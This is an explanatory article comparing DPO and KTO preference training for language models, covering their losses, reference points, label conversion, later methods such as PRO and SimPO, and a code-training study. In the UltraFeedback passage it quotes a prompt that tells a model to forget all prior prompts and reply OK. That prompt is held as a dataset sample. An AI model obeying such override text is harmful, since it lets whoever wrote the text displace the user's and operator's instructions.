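# Training language models on single good-or-bad labels versus preference pairs when feedback is scarce or imbalanced

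## Preference pairs, single labels and the two training losses

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers take a model that already writes fluent text and adjust it using judgements about particular answers. A person or another language model either compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or looks at one answer alone and marks it good or bad. Comparisons dominated the research until 2024 because the methods that worked best required them. That year, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that learns from single marks, and reported that it matched or beat the leading comparison-based method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. If that result holds up, it matters for anyone collecting feedback, because comparisons are scarce and expensive, while a product with a thumbs-up button collects single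 marks continually.

### Where preference training sits

Developers traditionally train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it does the same on a smaller set of example answers and so learns to imitate them. Preference training then adds information that imitation doesn't provide about which answers to avoid and which of two passable answers people like more.

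The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Direct Preference Optimization* that RLHF requires several models and constant sampling from one of them during training. Their replacement, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on comparisons with a single loss, the number that training tries to lower. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), introduced in 2024, is about as simple to run and uses single good-or-bad labels.

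DPO and KTO are both offline methods, meaning they learn from a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) classifies them together on this basis. Online methods instead draw fresh responses from the model while it trains. *HUMANLINE* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), one of whose authors led the KTO work, reads the recent literature as agreeing that online training has a higher performance ceiling but needs more compute and time and is less stable. A comparison of DPO and KTO is therefore a comparison between two of the less demanding methods. The original experiments also used models that are small by present standards, with at most 6 billion parameters for DPO in 2023.

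### What the records look like

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, maintains an open-source training library with code for both methods. *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code, gives a toy record with three fields: the prompt "The sky is", a chosen response "blue." and a rejected response "green." The two responses form a preference pair. The record in *KTO Trainer* has the same prompt, the single response "blue." and a binary label, which is True for good and False for bad. A response labeled good is a desirable example, and one labeled bad is an undesirable example.

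A preference pair requires two responses to the same prompt. It doesn't show whether either response is good, because the preferred one may only be the better of two poor answers. A binary label requires one response, which the judge marks as good or bad, but it doesn't rank the good responses against each other.

The KTO code converts preference pairs into binary labels by separating each pair and labeling the winner True and the loser False. Data made this way are split pairs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used this method to produce most of their binary data.

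### The datasets and measures that recur

Anthropic-HH, for "helpful and harmless", comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each step they chose the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The version that Rafailov and colleagues used has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one the worker preferred.

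The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers 385,000 preferences from Reddit comments in 18 forums instead of using instructed annotators. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment is preferred to another on the same post if it was posted later but scored higher. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), models trained on SHP performed worse than the untrained baseline in every model family on a test set drawn from Anthropic-HH. The paper suggests this is partly because forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies. The training mixture in the first KTO experiments included SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant.

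*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers, of 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 quality ratings.

UltraFeedback started as scores on individual responses, which were later turned into preference pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10 (*VPO*, 2024), and the version examined in *Data Checklist* (2024) has 64,000 pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives a clear example of the scoring. The prompt tells the model to forget all prior prompts and respond with OK. The response "OK." scored 10, and a chattier one that offered help scored 2. A preference pair built from these responses keeps their order but discards the scores.

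The most common measure of results is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. What a given win rate means depends on the comparison answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the answers that would have served as SFT targets, many of them written by people, so a 50% win rate in their results means the model matched fairly good text.

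The judge is usually GPT-4 or a similar model, and Rafailov and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human raters on summaries of Reddit posts. In the comparison involving DPO, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 67% of judgements, while two humans agreed with each other on 65%. This supports using GPT-4 in place of a human rater, but it also suggests that any single judgement is unreliable. They also found that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used a prompt that also asked about concision.

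AlpacaEval 2 is a public benchmark that reports a win rate on a fixed list of instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions on which a judge model grades each answer from 1 to 10. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, scored without a judge model by the share of final answers that are exactly right.

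### The reference model and the implied reward

Both methods start with two copies of one model, usually the model after SFT. Training updates one copy and leaves the other frozen as the reference model, which provides a baseline for measuring how far the trained copy drifts.

For a prompt x and a response y, write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training produces y, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. The implied reward is the log of their ratio:

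r(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Before training starts, the two copies agree, so every implied reward is zero. A value of +5 means training has made the response about 148 times more likely, and −5 means about 148 times less likely. The change per token is much smaller, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. For a 200-token response, an implied reward of −5 makes each token about 2.5% less likely on average.

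Papers define the implied reward differently. Rafailov and colleagues multiply this log ratio by a setting called beta and call the product the implicit reward, and the training logs in Hugging Face's library use the same definition. With beta at 0.1, a log ratio of +5 appears in those logs as 0.5.

### The DPO loss

DPO's derivation starts from the RLHF objective and removes the reward model by algebra. Suppose each response has some hidden true reward R(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring response y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser) depends only on the difference:

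P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 at zero. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from the 1950s. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward minus beta times its divergence from the reference model, and that problem has an exact solution:

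π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · r(x, y) + β · log Z(x)

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for the winner and the loser, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is a statement about preferences that involves only the model and its reference. Training then maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences, which for one pair means minimising

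L_DPO = −log σ( β · ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) )

The loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs. It falls as the gap between the two implied rewards grows.

Beta sets how large a gap is needed for a low loss. The quantity inside σ reaches 1 at a gap of 10 when beta is 0.1, and at a gap of 2 when beta is 0.5. A higher beta therefore gives the same loss with less movement away from the reference model, which fits its origin as the strength of the penalty on that movement.

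Each gradient step raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser with the same weight, β · σ(−β · gap). The weight is near zero for pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin, and near its maximum, β, for pairs it orders wrongly by a wide margin.

### The KTO loss

KTO has no second response to subtract, so it needs something else to measure a response against. For a desirable example the loss is

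λ_D · ( 1 − σ( β · ( r(x, y) − z₀ ) ) )

and for an undesirable example it is

λ_U · ( 1 − σ( β · ( z₀ − r(x, y) ) ) )

with the average taken over all examples. Training lowers the loss by moving desirable responses above the reference point z₀ and undesirable ones below it. The S-shaped curve and the reference point come from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value outcomes as gains or losses from a baseline, with less sensitivity further out and more weight on losses. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds a recent method for training code models on this same loss.

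Beta again controls how quickly the curve flattens, and so how far the model has to move before an example stops affecting training. In DPO, beta comes from the drift penalty. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead introduce it as a measure of risk aversion, but describe its practical effect as similar.

The multipliers λ_D and λ_U are the class weights. Both default to 1, and developers change them mainly when good or bad examples are scarce.

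The reference point takes more explaining. In principle z₀ is the divergence between the model in training and the reference model for the given prompt, which is the average implied reward over responses that the model itself would produce. Computing it would mean sampling responses throughout training, the expense that offline methods exist to avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the batch at hand:

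1. Take the m prompts and responses in a small batch and shift the responses by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and the last prompt with response 1.
2. Compute the implied reward of each mismatched pair.
3. Average them, and if the average is negative, use zero.

If the four mismatched pairs in a batch have implied rewards of 6, −1, 4 and −1, the estimate is their mean, 2, and it applies to every example in the batch.

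The prompts and responses used to estimate the baseline z₀ are deliberately mismatched. The matched responses are often in the data because they are conspicuously good or bad, so their implied rewards tend to be extreme and would make a poor baseline. Mismatched responses also capture changes unrelated to the prompt. If the model learns to favour a stock phrase everywhere, the implied reward of a desirable response containing it rises, but so does z₀, and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss further, the model has to raise the implied reward of good responses specifically for their own prompts.

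Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the estimate, z₀, is biased. It requires an extra pass through the model and is noisy in small batches. Hugging Face advises at least four examples per step and warns that a large effective batch (the total over several accumulated steps) does not fix an estimate made from very small batches. No gradient flows through z₀, so it affects training only by changing where each example sits on the curve. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed it at zero while training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 49.5%, a moderate loss for removing a whole component. They consider the estimate dispensable when SFT on the same desirable examples came first, because it then quickly goes to zero.

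The KTO paper interprets DPO as also having a reference point, which is the implied reward of the losing response in the pair. KTO instead compares every response in a batch with a single estimate of general drift.

### One pair under both losses

Suppose beta is 0.1, the class weights are 1 and the reference point is 2. Suppose also that, partway through training, the better response in a pair has an implied reward of +5 and the worse one has −5, and that KTO receives the better response as a desirable example and the worse one as an undesirable example.

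For DPO, the gap between the two responses is 10. Multiplying it by beta gives 1, so the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. For KTO, the desirable response is 3 above the reference point, which gives 1 − σ(0.3), or 0.43. The undesirable response is 7 below it, which gives 1 − σ(0.7), or 0.33.

Now lower both implied rewards by 20 and hold the reference point at 2.

| | Implied rewards (better, worse) | DPO loss | KTO term, desirable | KTO term, undesirable |
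|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +5, −5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| After | −15, −25 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The gap is still 10, so the DPO loss stays at 0.31, but the KTO terms change a great deal. The desirable response is now 17 below the reference point, and its term is close to the maximum of 1. The undesirable response is 27 below, so lowering it further would reduce the loss by almost nothing. DPO depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, whereas KTO trains desirable responses to score above the reference point and undesirable ones below it, and the other response in the pair does not affect where that point is.

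Holding the reference point fixed is a mild simplification. If the mismatched pairs had also dropped by 20, their average would be −18 and the estimate would be clamped at zero. The KTO terms would then be 0.82 and 0.08, hardly different from before.

A high loss such as 0.85 does not guarantee a strong correction, because KTO's loss curve is flat at both ends. KTO weights each example's gradient by the class weight times β · σ(1 − σ), where σ is evaluated at β times the response's distance from the reference point. This weight peaks at the reference point and shrinks in both directions, which matters once some labels are wrong. In the example, the upward push on the desirable response drops from 0.024 to 0.013 after the shift, and the downward push on the undesirable one drops from 0.022 to 0.006. A larger share of the total push therefore goes to raising the desirable response, which has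 become less likely, but both pushes are weaker than before. DPO's weight is 0.027 on both responses before and after the shift.

Rafailov and colleagues show that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model under the RLHF objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that two such functions can assign different values to the same responses when the reference point is held fixed. They take this to mean that comparisons alone do not determine how good people find an answer.

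DPO's loss does not change when the implied rewards of both responses shift by the same amount, and it is less clear from the theory whether this does any harm. It does none at the exact optimum, because a model's probabilities must add up to one across all possible responses and so cannot all fall together. But training covers only the few responses recorded for each prompt. Those can fall together, and the lost probability goes to text that nobody has judged. Hugging Face notes that in practice DPO typically widens the gap between the two responses by suppressing the rejected one rather than by raising the preferred one. KTO can drift in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable examples decline together.

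Absolute scoring also depends more on accurate labels. If a decent response is labelled bad only because it lost to a better one, KTO still trains the model to score it below the reference point, whereas under DPO it need only score a little below the winner.

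## Three views on whether comparisons are needed

Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that single labels are enough if the loss suits them. Others have stayed with preference pairs, partly because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and partly because DPO has proved hard to beat when other methods get the same tuning. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) argue in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that the label format matters less than how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its reference model.

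### The case for single labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preference pairs, so a developer can gather more of them and retrain more often. They add that this also makes it easier to collect feedback from groups that existing datasets underrepresent, and to train different models for different users.

They designed KTO expecting more data to make up for a weaker signal. They were surprised that it succeeded on split pairs, which provided no extra judgements. They explain this by arguing that the shape of the loss produces much of the benefit that people credit to comparisons.

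To support this they define a family of "human-aware losses". Up to scaling, a loss belongs to the family if it has the form

loss = average of a · v( r(x, y) − reference ) + constant

Here v is a non-decreasing function, the reference is the average implied reward over a chosen set of responses, and neither a nor v depends on the model being trained. DPO fits this form, as does the clipped version of PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. SLiC, which trains on pairs with a different loss, does not fit, and neither does conditional SFT, which trains on good and bad responses with a marker for each and then requests good responses when the model is used.

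This lets them separate the format of the data from the form of the loss. SLiC learns from pairs but is outside the family, while a simplified offline PPO is inside it and receives only +1 for each winner and −1 for each loser. The simplified PPO performed about as well as DPO on every model except the largest, and the losses in the family matched or beat those outside it at every size. They conclude that comparisons may be unnecessary when the loss has the right form, though they concede that it is difficult to say whether belonging to the family is what helps. The evidence is suggestive but thin, since it covers four methods and the differences were statistically clear only on the larger models.

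"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" says that no single loss is best everywhere, and that DPO should do better than KTO on pairs with little noise and few intransitive preferences (cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A). This is because KTO gives little weight to examples far from the reference point. Some of those examples are mislabelled, but others are correct and hard to learn, and a model that learns too little from them underfits. The paper also notes that KTO's value curve comes from experiments with monetary gambles, which people almost certainly value differently from text.

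Their explanation for why KTO did well is partly an inference after the fact. They reason that public datasets pool many annotators who probably contradict each other, and that KTO handles contradictions better. This is plausible, but they assume the annotators disagree and do not vary the amount of disagreement to test its effect.

### The case for comparisons

The main theoretical argument for pairs comes from the DPO derivation, in which terms that depend only on the prompt cancel. These terms do not cancel with single labels, so each label reflects both the quality of the answer and the difficulty of the question.

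Suppose a judge marks an answer good with probability σ(quality + ease), where quality is +1 for a strong answer and −1 for a weak one, and ease is +2 for an easy prompt and −2 for a hard one. Suppose also that when the judge compares two answers to the same prompt, it prefers the stronger with probability σ(difference in quality).

| | Strong answer marked good | Weak answer marked good | Strong answer preferred to weak |
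|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| Hard prompt | 27% | 5% | 88% |

The weak answer to the easy prompt gets a good label far more often than the strong answer to the hard one, but comparing the two answers to a prompt is equally informative for both prompts. If a dataset has many labels for each prompt, they still rank the answers to that prompt correctly, since 95% is above 73%. The problem mainly affects data with one labelled response per prompt, which is the usual form of feedback from a product's users.

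KTO's reference point does not fix this, because it measures how far the model has drifted, not how hard the question was.

Supporters of single labels reasonably reply that a developer sometimes needs to know an answer's absolute quality. If every recorded answer to a prompt is poor, the model should move away from all of them, but a comparison rewards the least bad one.

The second argument for pairs is empirical. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned DPO and seven alternatives, including KTO, and reported that "many variants of DPO do not empirically present an advantage over standard DPO". In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) tuned KTO and two other variants separately on mathematical reasoning and found that none improved on DPO.

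Separate tuning matters because the best settings differ between methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times DPO's, but in most of their experiments they gave every method DPO's default rate. If anything, that should have handicapped KTO, so an unfair choice of learning rate does not obviously explain their result.

The design of the experiment by Lahlou and colleagues also favours DPO. They started from worked solutions to school maths problems, took a correct step as the preferred response, and replaced its digits at random to make the rejected one. A step such as "12 − 5 = 7" might become "38 − 1 = 4". The labels are almost certainly right, and the two responses differ only where the error is, whereas a bad label on the corrupted step alone would apply equally to its correct words. Even the KTO paper predicts that DPO will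 do better on clean, consistent pairs like these.

Meng and colleagues do not defend DPO as it stands. Their own method, SimPO, keeps the pair and changes how each response is scored:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The score is the average log probability per token, where |y| is the length of the response, and γ is the margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. SimPO uses no reference model. The paper argues that a model generates text from its own probabilities alone, so the winner can have the higher implied reward under DPO and still be the less likely response. It reports that SimPO outperformed DPO and the other alternatives, which it presents as a sign that the gains come from using pairs better.

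Both papers used training data that already came as preference pairs, so their results help show which loss to use once the pairs exist. They do not show what happens if the same budget would buy many more single labels.

SimPO also has no explicit constraint on how far the model drifts. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the model's resistance to forgetting. They warn that in principle the model could reach a low loss while producing degenerate text.

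### The case that restraint matters more than format

Guo and colleagues examine that danger in DPO itself, whose loss stays the same when the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor. They call the problem likelihood underdetermination. After pretraining or SFT, the recorded responses are far more probable than nonsense, so their probabilities can drop a lot. Training tends to lower them, and once the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is wide, DPO's gradient is too small to restore them.

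Their diagnosis comes from rewriting the DPO loss. Imagine unlimited data, with pairs drawn from a distribution μ that covers every possible response to a prompt, and let p be the true probability that y₁ beats y₂. Write d for β · ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), so that σ(d) is the probability the model implies. The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which splits into two parts:

σ(d) − p = ( σ(d) − ½ ) − ( p − ½ )

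The first bracket depends only on the model and the second only on people's preferences. Averaging the second over all possible opponents y′ gives each response a score of its own:

s(y) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′) − ½

A response that beats three quarters of the alternatives scores +¼, and one that loses to all of them scores −½. The first bracket is the slope of a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d). Guo and colleagues prove that the following loss has the same gradient as DPO's:

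L = −β · E[ s(y) · log π(y) ] + ½ · E[ KL( fair coin ‖ coin with probability σ(d) ) ]

E stands for an average over responses drawn from μ, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call the first term the optimizer. It raises or lowers the probability of each response according to that response's own score, without comparing it to another response. A binary label or a rating can therefore serve as a rough estimate of s(y), which is why they regard the feedback format as secondary. The second term, the regularizer, uses no labels. When μ covers every response, this term reaches zero only if the trained model matches the reference model exactly.

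Real datasets usually supply two responses per prompt. Estimating both the optimizer and the regularizer from those two gives the ordinary DPO loss. The winner's score is then +¼ and the loser's −¼, so shifting both log probabilities by the same amount has no net effect on the optimizer. The regularizer does not change either, because it depends only on the gap between the log probabilities. Neither term compares the two responses with the other text the model could write, and the loss does not determine their absolute likelihoods.

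The remedy is to apply the regularizer to responses that nobody has judged, which is possible because it needs no labels. With the full regularizer, any optimal model keeps all unlabelled responses at the same ratio, C, to the reference model. Responses with positive scores end up above C and those with negative scores below it. KTO's reference point is meant to have a similar effect, but here the effect follows from DPO's own loss.

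Nobody can sum over all possible text, so Guo and colleagues treat everything unlabelled as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, which training computes anyway. The resulting method is proximalized preference optimization (PRO):

L_PRO = −β · E[ ŝ(y) · log π(y) ] + (α/2) · E[ KL( fair coin ‖ coin with probability σ(d) ) ]

The first average now runs over the labelled responses, and ŝ is the score estimated from the data. The second average runs over the labelled responses and the hyper response.

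For a preference pair, under one choice of settings, the loss becomes DPO's loss on the real pair plus the losses on two invented comparisons, each a tie between one labelled response and everything else (the hyper response). In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, the implied rewards fell from +5 and −5 to −15 and −25 while the DPO loss stayed at 0.31. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response's implied reward stays near zero. With the two ties added, the loss rises from 1.76 before the shift to 2.59 after it, so the loss now penalises the fall.

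Alpha multiplies the regularizer, so it sets the balance between following the labels and staying near the reference model. In the same setting, with alpha at 2.25, the loss is lowest when the implied rewards are about +7.6 and −7.6. Doubling alpha changes these to about +3.4 and −3.4.

Raising beta also limits movement, since it shrinks these values in proportion, but alpha also affects whether training has a natural place to stop. If alpha is too small, the loss can keep falling as the probability of a bad response approaches zero. Guo and colleagues prove that a large enough alpha guarantees an optimum, and the threshold in their proof does not depend on beta. This may be why, when they removed almost all the good examples from a dataset, raising alpha rescued the model and raising beta did not.

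The theory has a weak point when the data are single labels. It treats a good label as evidence that a response beats typical alternatives to the same prompt, but a real judge may apply an absolute standard or react to the difficulty of the question. The estimated score for binary data is the label, counted as +½ or −½, minus the average label. For a prompt with one good response and nine bad ones, the good one scores 0.9 and each bad one −0.1, which is a sensible correction for imbalance. If a prompt has only one label, subtracting the average within that prompt always gives zero. The average then has to come from other prompts, so the score may reflect how difficult the prompt is rather than how good the response is.

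Guo and colleagues found that the pair and binary versions of PRO performed similarly, as their argument predicts. However, their binary data came from splitting preference pairs, so the test compares two ways of using the same judgements. They also found that KTO's answers grew much longer during training, which suggests that absolute scoring does not prevent drift by itself. Other researchers attribute the falling likelihoods to training dynamics, for example to the similarity of the two responses in a pair. If they are right, a better regularizer may address only part of the cause.

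### Advice on choosing a loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO the natural choice when the feedback is already binary, especially if good and bad examples are unequal in number. For preference pairs, they recommend DPO if the pairs have little noise and few contradictions, and KTO if they have enough of both for its better worst-case behaviour to matter. A developer who uses KTO on clean data can reduce the risk of underfitting with a lower beta and more passes through the data. For ratings, they suggest choosing a threshold that separates good from bad and giving extreme scores more weight.

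They also warn that DPO's best settings may not carry over to KTO, even for beta, which appears in both losses. Meng and colleagues likewise call tuning crucial for every offline method they tried. Roitman's (2026) practitioner guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has sections on DPO variants and when each fails, and on selecting beta.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on converting pairs into single labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues label the winner good and the loser bad, a rule they call naive but serviceable. The argument for pairs implies that this rule throws information away. Guo and colleagues rewrite a lone pair as two equal and opposite scores, so splitting it should lose little information. The views also differ on how KTO and DPO compare when trained on the same data. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the better method to depend on noise, while Meng's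 and Lahlou's groups found no advantage for KTO. Guo and colleagues would expect a small gap once both losses restrain drift.

Imbalance is a problem only for single labels, since every pair contains one winner and one loser. Ethayarajh and colleagues handle it with class weights, while Guo and colleagues argue that a severe shortage also calls for a stronger regularizer. Ethayarajh and colleagues also consider it an advantage with noisy data that their loss largely ignores examples far from the reference point. The table above suggests a difficulty, because labels that reflect hard prompts are a systematic error and need not fall far from that point.

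Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that sufficiently large models can skip SFT before KTO but not before DPO. Meng's and Lahlou's groups started preference training from fine-tuned models, so their results do not test this claim. Under Guo and colleagues' account, any such difference would come from DPO's weaker control over absolute likelihoods.

The argument that single labels are abundant depends most on feedback from real users, where the evidence from all four groups is weakest. They trained on public research datasets, responses ranked by another model, or deliberately corrupted answers, rather than on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that a product collects.

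## What changes when comparisons become single labels

Most published tests of KTO against DPO use feedback that was collected as comparisons. The standard academic datasets (Anthropic-HH, SHP and OpenAssistant) come as pairs, so researchers must split each pair into two labels before running KTO. The split discards the link between the two responses and marks one as good and the other as bad, although the judge only said which was better.

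### From pairs to labels

Suppose a judge rates two answers to one prompt 2 and 3 out of 10, and two answers to another prompt 8 and 9.

| Rating | As a comparison | After splitting | With a cutoff at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | loses to the 3 | bad | bad |
| 3 | beats the 2 | good | bad |
| 8 | loses to the 9 | bad | good |
| 9 | beats the 8 | good | good |

Splitting the pairs labels the answer that scored 3 good and the answer that scored 8 bad, which is wrong on an absolute scale. Using a cutoff gives sensible labels, but both answers to each prompt get the same label, so the labels no longer show which answer was preferred.

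Ethayarajh and colleagues call the conversion naive because it assumes that every winner is a typical desirable response and every loser a typical undesirable one. They adopted it for simplicity and expected a more careful method to do better. Their results on split pairs may therefore understate KTO's performance.

But splitting pairs also guarantees that every prompt has one good and one bad label. In a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, an easy prompt can collect mostly good labels, so a good result on split pairs is weak evidence of how well KTO works on real binary feedback.

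The wrong labels do no harm at the start of training, when every implied reward and the reference point are zero. DPO's gradient weight on each response is then β/2 and KTO's is β/4, so both losses raise the 3 and the 9 and lower the 2 and the 8 in the same proportions. If the 9 later reaches an implied reward of +40 while the 8 is still at 0, with β at 0.1 and the reference point at 0, DPO has nearly stopped training on this pair, and its weight on the 8 is 0.0018. KTO still pushes the 8 down with a weight of 0.025, about 14 times as large, because that weight depends only on the 8's implied reward relative to the reference point.

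Preference pairs lose information too. Both comparisons in the table have a margin of one point, and their pair labels would be the same if it were eight. DPO's loss treats every recorded preference as certain, so its target probability for the winner is always 1. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) replaces that target with σ(γ · margin), where γ is a tuned scale. With γ at 0.5, a one-point margin gives a target of 62% and an eight-point margin gives 98%.

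Kim and colleagues compared DPO with their margin-based loss on MT-Bench, using Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Trained on UltraFeedback, the model scored 7.40 with DPO and 7.53 with margins. Trained on SHP, it scored 6.49 with DPO, below its 6.84 before preference training, and 7.23 with margins. The SHP sample deliberately included pairs with small score differences, which suits a method that discounts them. Margins also don't fix the ratings example, because a pair rated 2 and 3 gets the same target as a pair rated 8 and 9. For binary labels, Kim and colleagues suggest weighting each response's loss by how desirable the response is.

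Ratings can miss preferences that a direct comparison picks up. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5, then say which they preferred and by how much. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A good-or-bad label has two levels instead of five, so it would produce more ties. Annotators could also answer that neither response was valid. Wang and colleagues dropped those answers, but KTO could have used both responses as undesirable examples.

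In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also turned ratings into preference pairs and found the results "comparatively lackluster" for training reward models. They attribute this to people having different expectations when rating one answer than when ranking two. Model judges may behave differently. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, reports better results when a language model scored each response separately and the researchers built DPO pairs from the scores than when prompts had the model compare responses directly.

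### From labels to pairs

Going the other way, a set of good-or-bad labels yields a preference pair only if one prompt has both a good and a bad response. Suppose a developer samples k responses to a prompt and each is good with probability p, independently of the others. All k are good with probability p^k and all are bad with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of getting at least one pair is

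1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Samples per prompt (k) | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 50% |
| 4 | 8% | 34% | 88% |
| 8 | 15% | 57% | 99% |
| 16 | 28% | 81% | nearly 100% |

With four samples per prompt and a 10% pass rate, about two thirds of prompts produce no pair, so DPO can't use their labels. The table is symmetric, so the same is true at a 90% pass rate.

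Real prompts differ in difficulty, which lowers the yield further. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%, four samples per prompt produce a pair for only 34% of prompts, compared with 88% if every prompt had a pass rate of 50%. Most of the prompts that drop out are ones the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. DPO then learns little from the hardest prompts, while KTO still uses their failures as undesirable examples.

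A dataset with only one rated response per prompt contains no preference pairs. To create a pair, the developer would have to generate a second response and pay someone to judge it. Ethayarajh and colleagues simulated this setting by keeping one response per prompt from a preference dataset.

Researchers can still link a binary loss to DPO's objective without pairs. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) summarises binary classifier optimization (BCO), a 2025 method that treats the implied reward as a classifier's score and trains it to separate thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses. Minimising this loss also minimises an upper bound on DPO's. The reason is easy to see for one pair. Write a for β times the implied reward of the good response and b for the same quantity for the bad one. Then

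σ(a) · σ(−b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a) + e^b + e^(b−a)) ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(b−a)) = σ(a − b)

Taking negative logs turns the left side into the binary loss on the two responses and the right side into DPO's loss on the pair. The binary loss is at least as large as DPO's. In the earlier example, with implied rewards of +5 and −5 and beta at 0.1, the binary loss is 0.95 and DPO's is 0.31. When both rewards fall by 20, the binary loss rises to 1.78.

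The binary loss is the sum of one term for good responses and one for bad responses, so a developer can estimate each from different prompts. But the bound then holds only if the good and bad labels come from similar prompts, which they won't if users mostly mark down answers to hard questions. The bound also doesn't cover KTO, because KTO's loss on an example can't exceed the class weight, while DPO's can grow without limit.

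### A test with labels that start out binary

Code avoids the conversion problem because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The August 2026 study *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* used these pass-or-fail labels to train several models that had already had substantial post-training. It mainly tested a method that also labels individual functions, with ordinary KTO and DPO as baselines.

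The researchers had each model write eight solutions to each of 5,018 Python problems by filling in a skeleton of empty functions. They ran the solutions against each problem's tests and kept at most one passing and one failing solution per problem. They trained KTO on every solution they kept, and DPO on pairs of passing and failing solutions to the same problem. Both methods ran for one epoch with beta at 0.1, and KTO's learning rate was twice DPO's.

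The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four coding benchmarks, with DPO's score before KTO's.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 69.5, 70.1 | 66.4, 64.8 | 5.4, 6.1 | 5.6, 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 85.4, 87.8 | 74.1, 74.1 | 11.5, 11.5 | 11.2, 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 79.9, 79.3 | 74.9, 74.9 | 11.5, 12.2 | 12.7, 12.7 |
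| Qwen2.5 7B (general-purpose) | 81.7, 82.3 | 84.4, 84.7 | 14.9, 15.5 | 14.2, 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, KTO only, three seeds | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 74.3 ± 0.3 | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 10.9 ± 0.6 |

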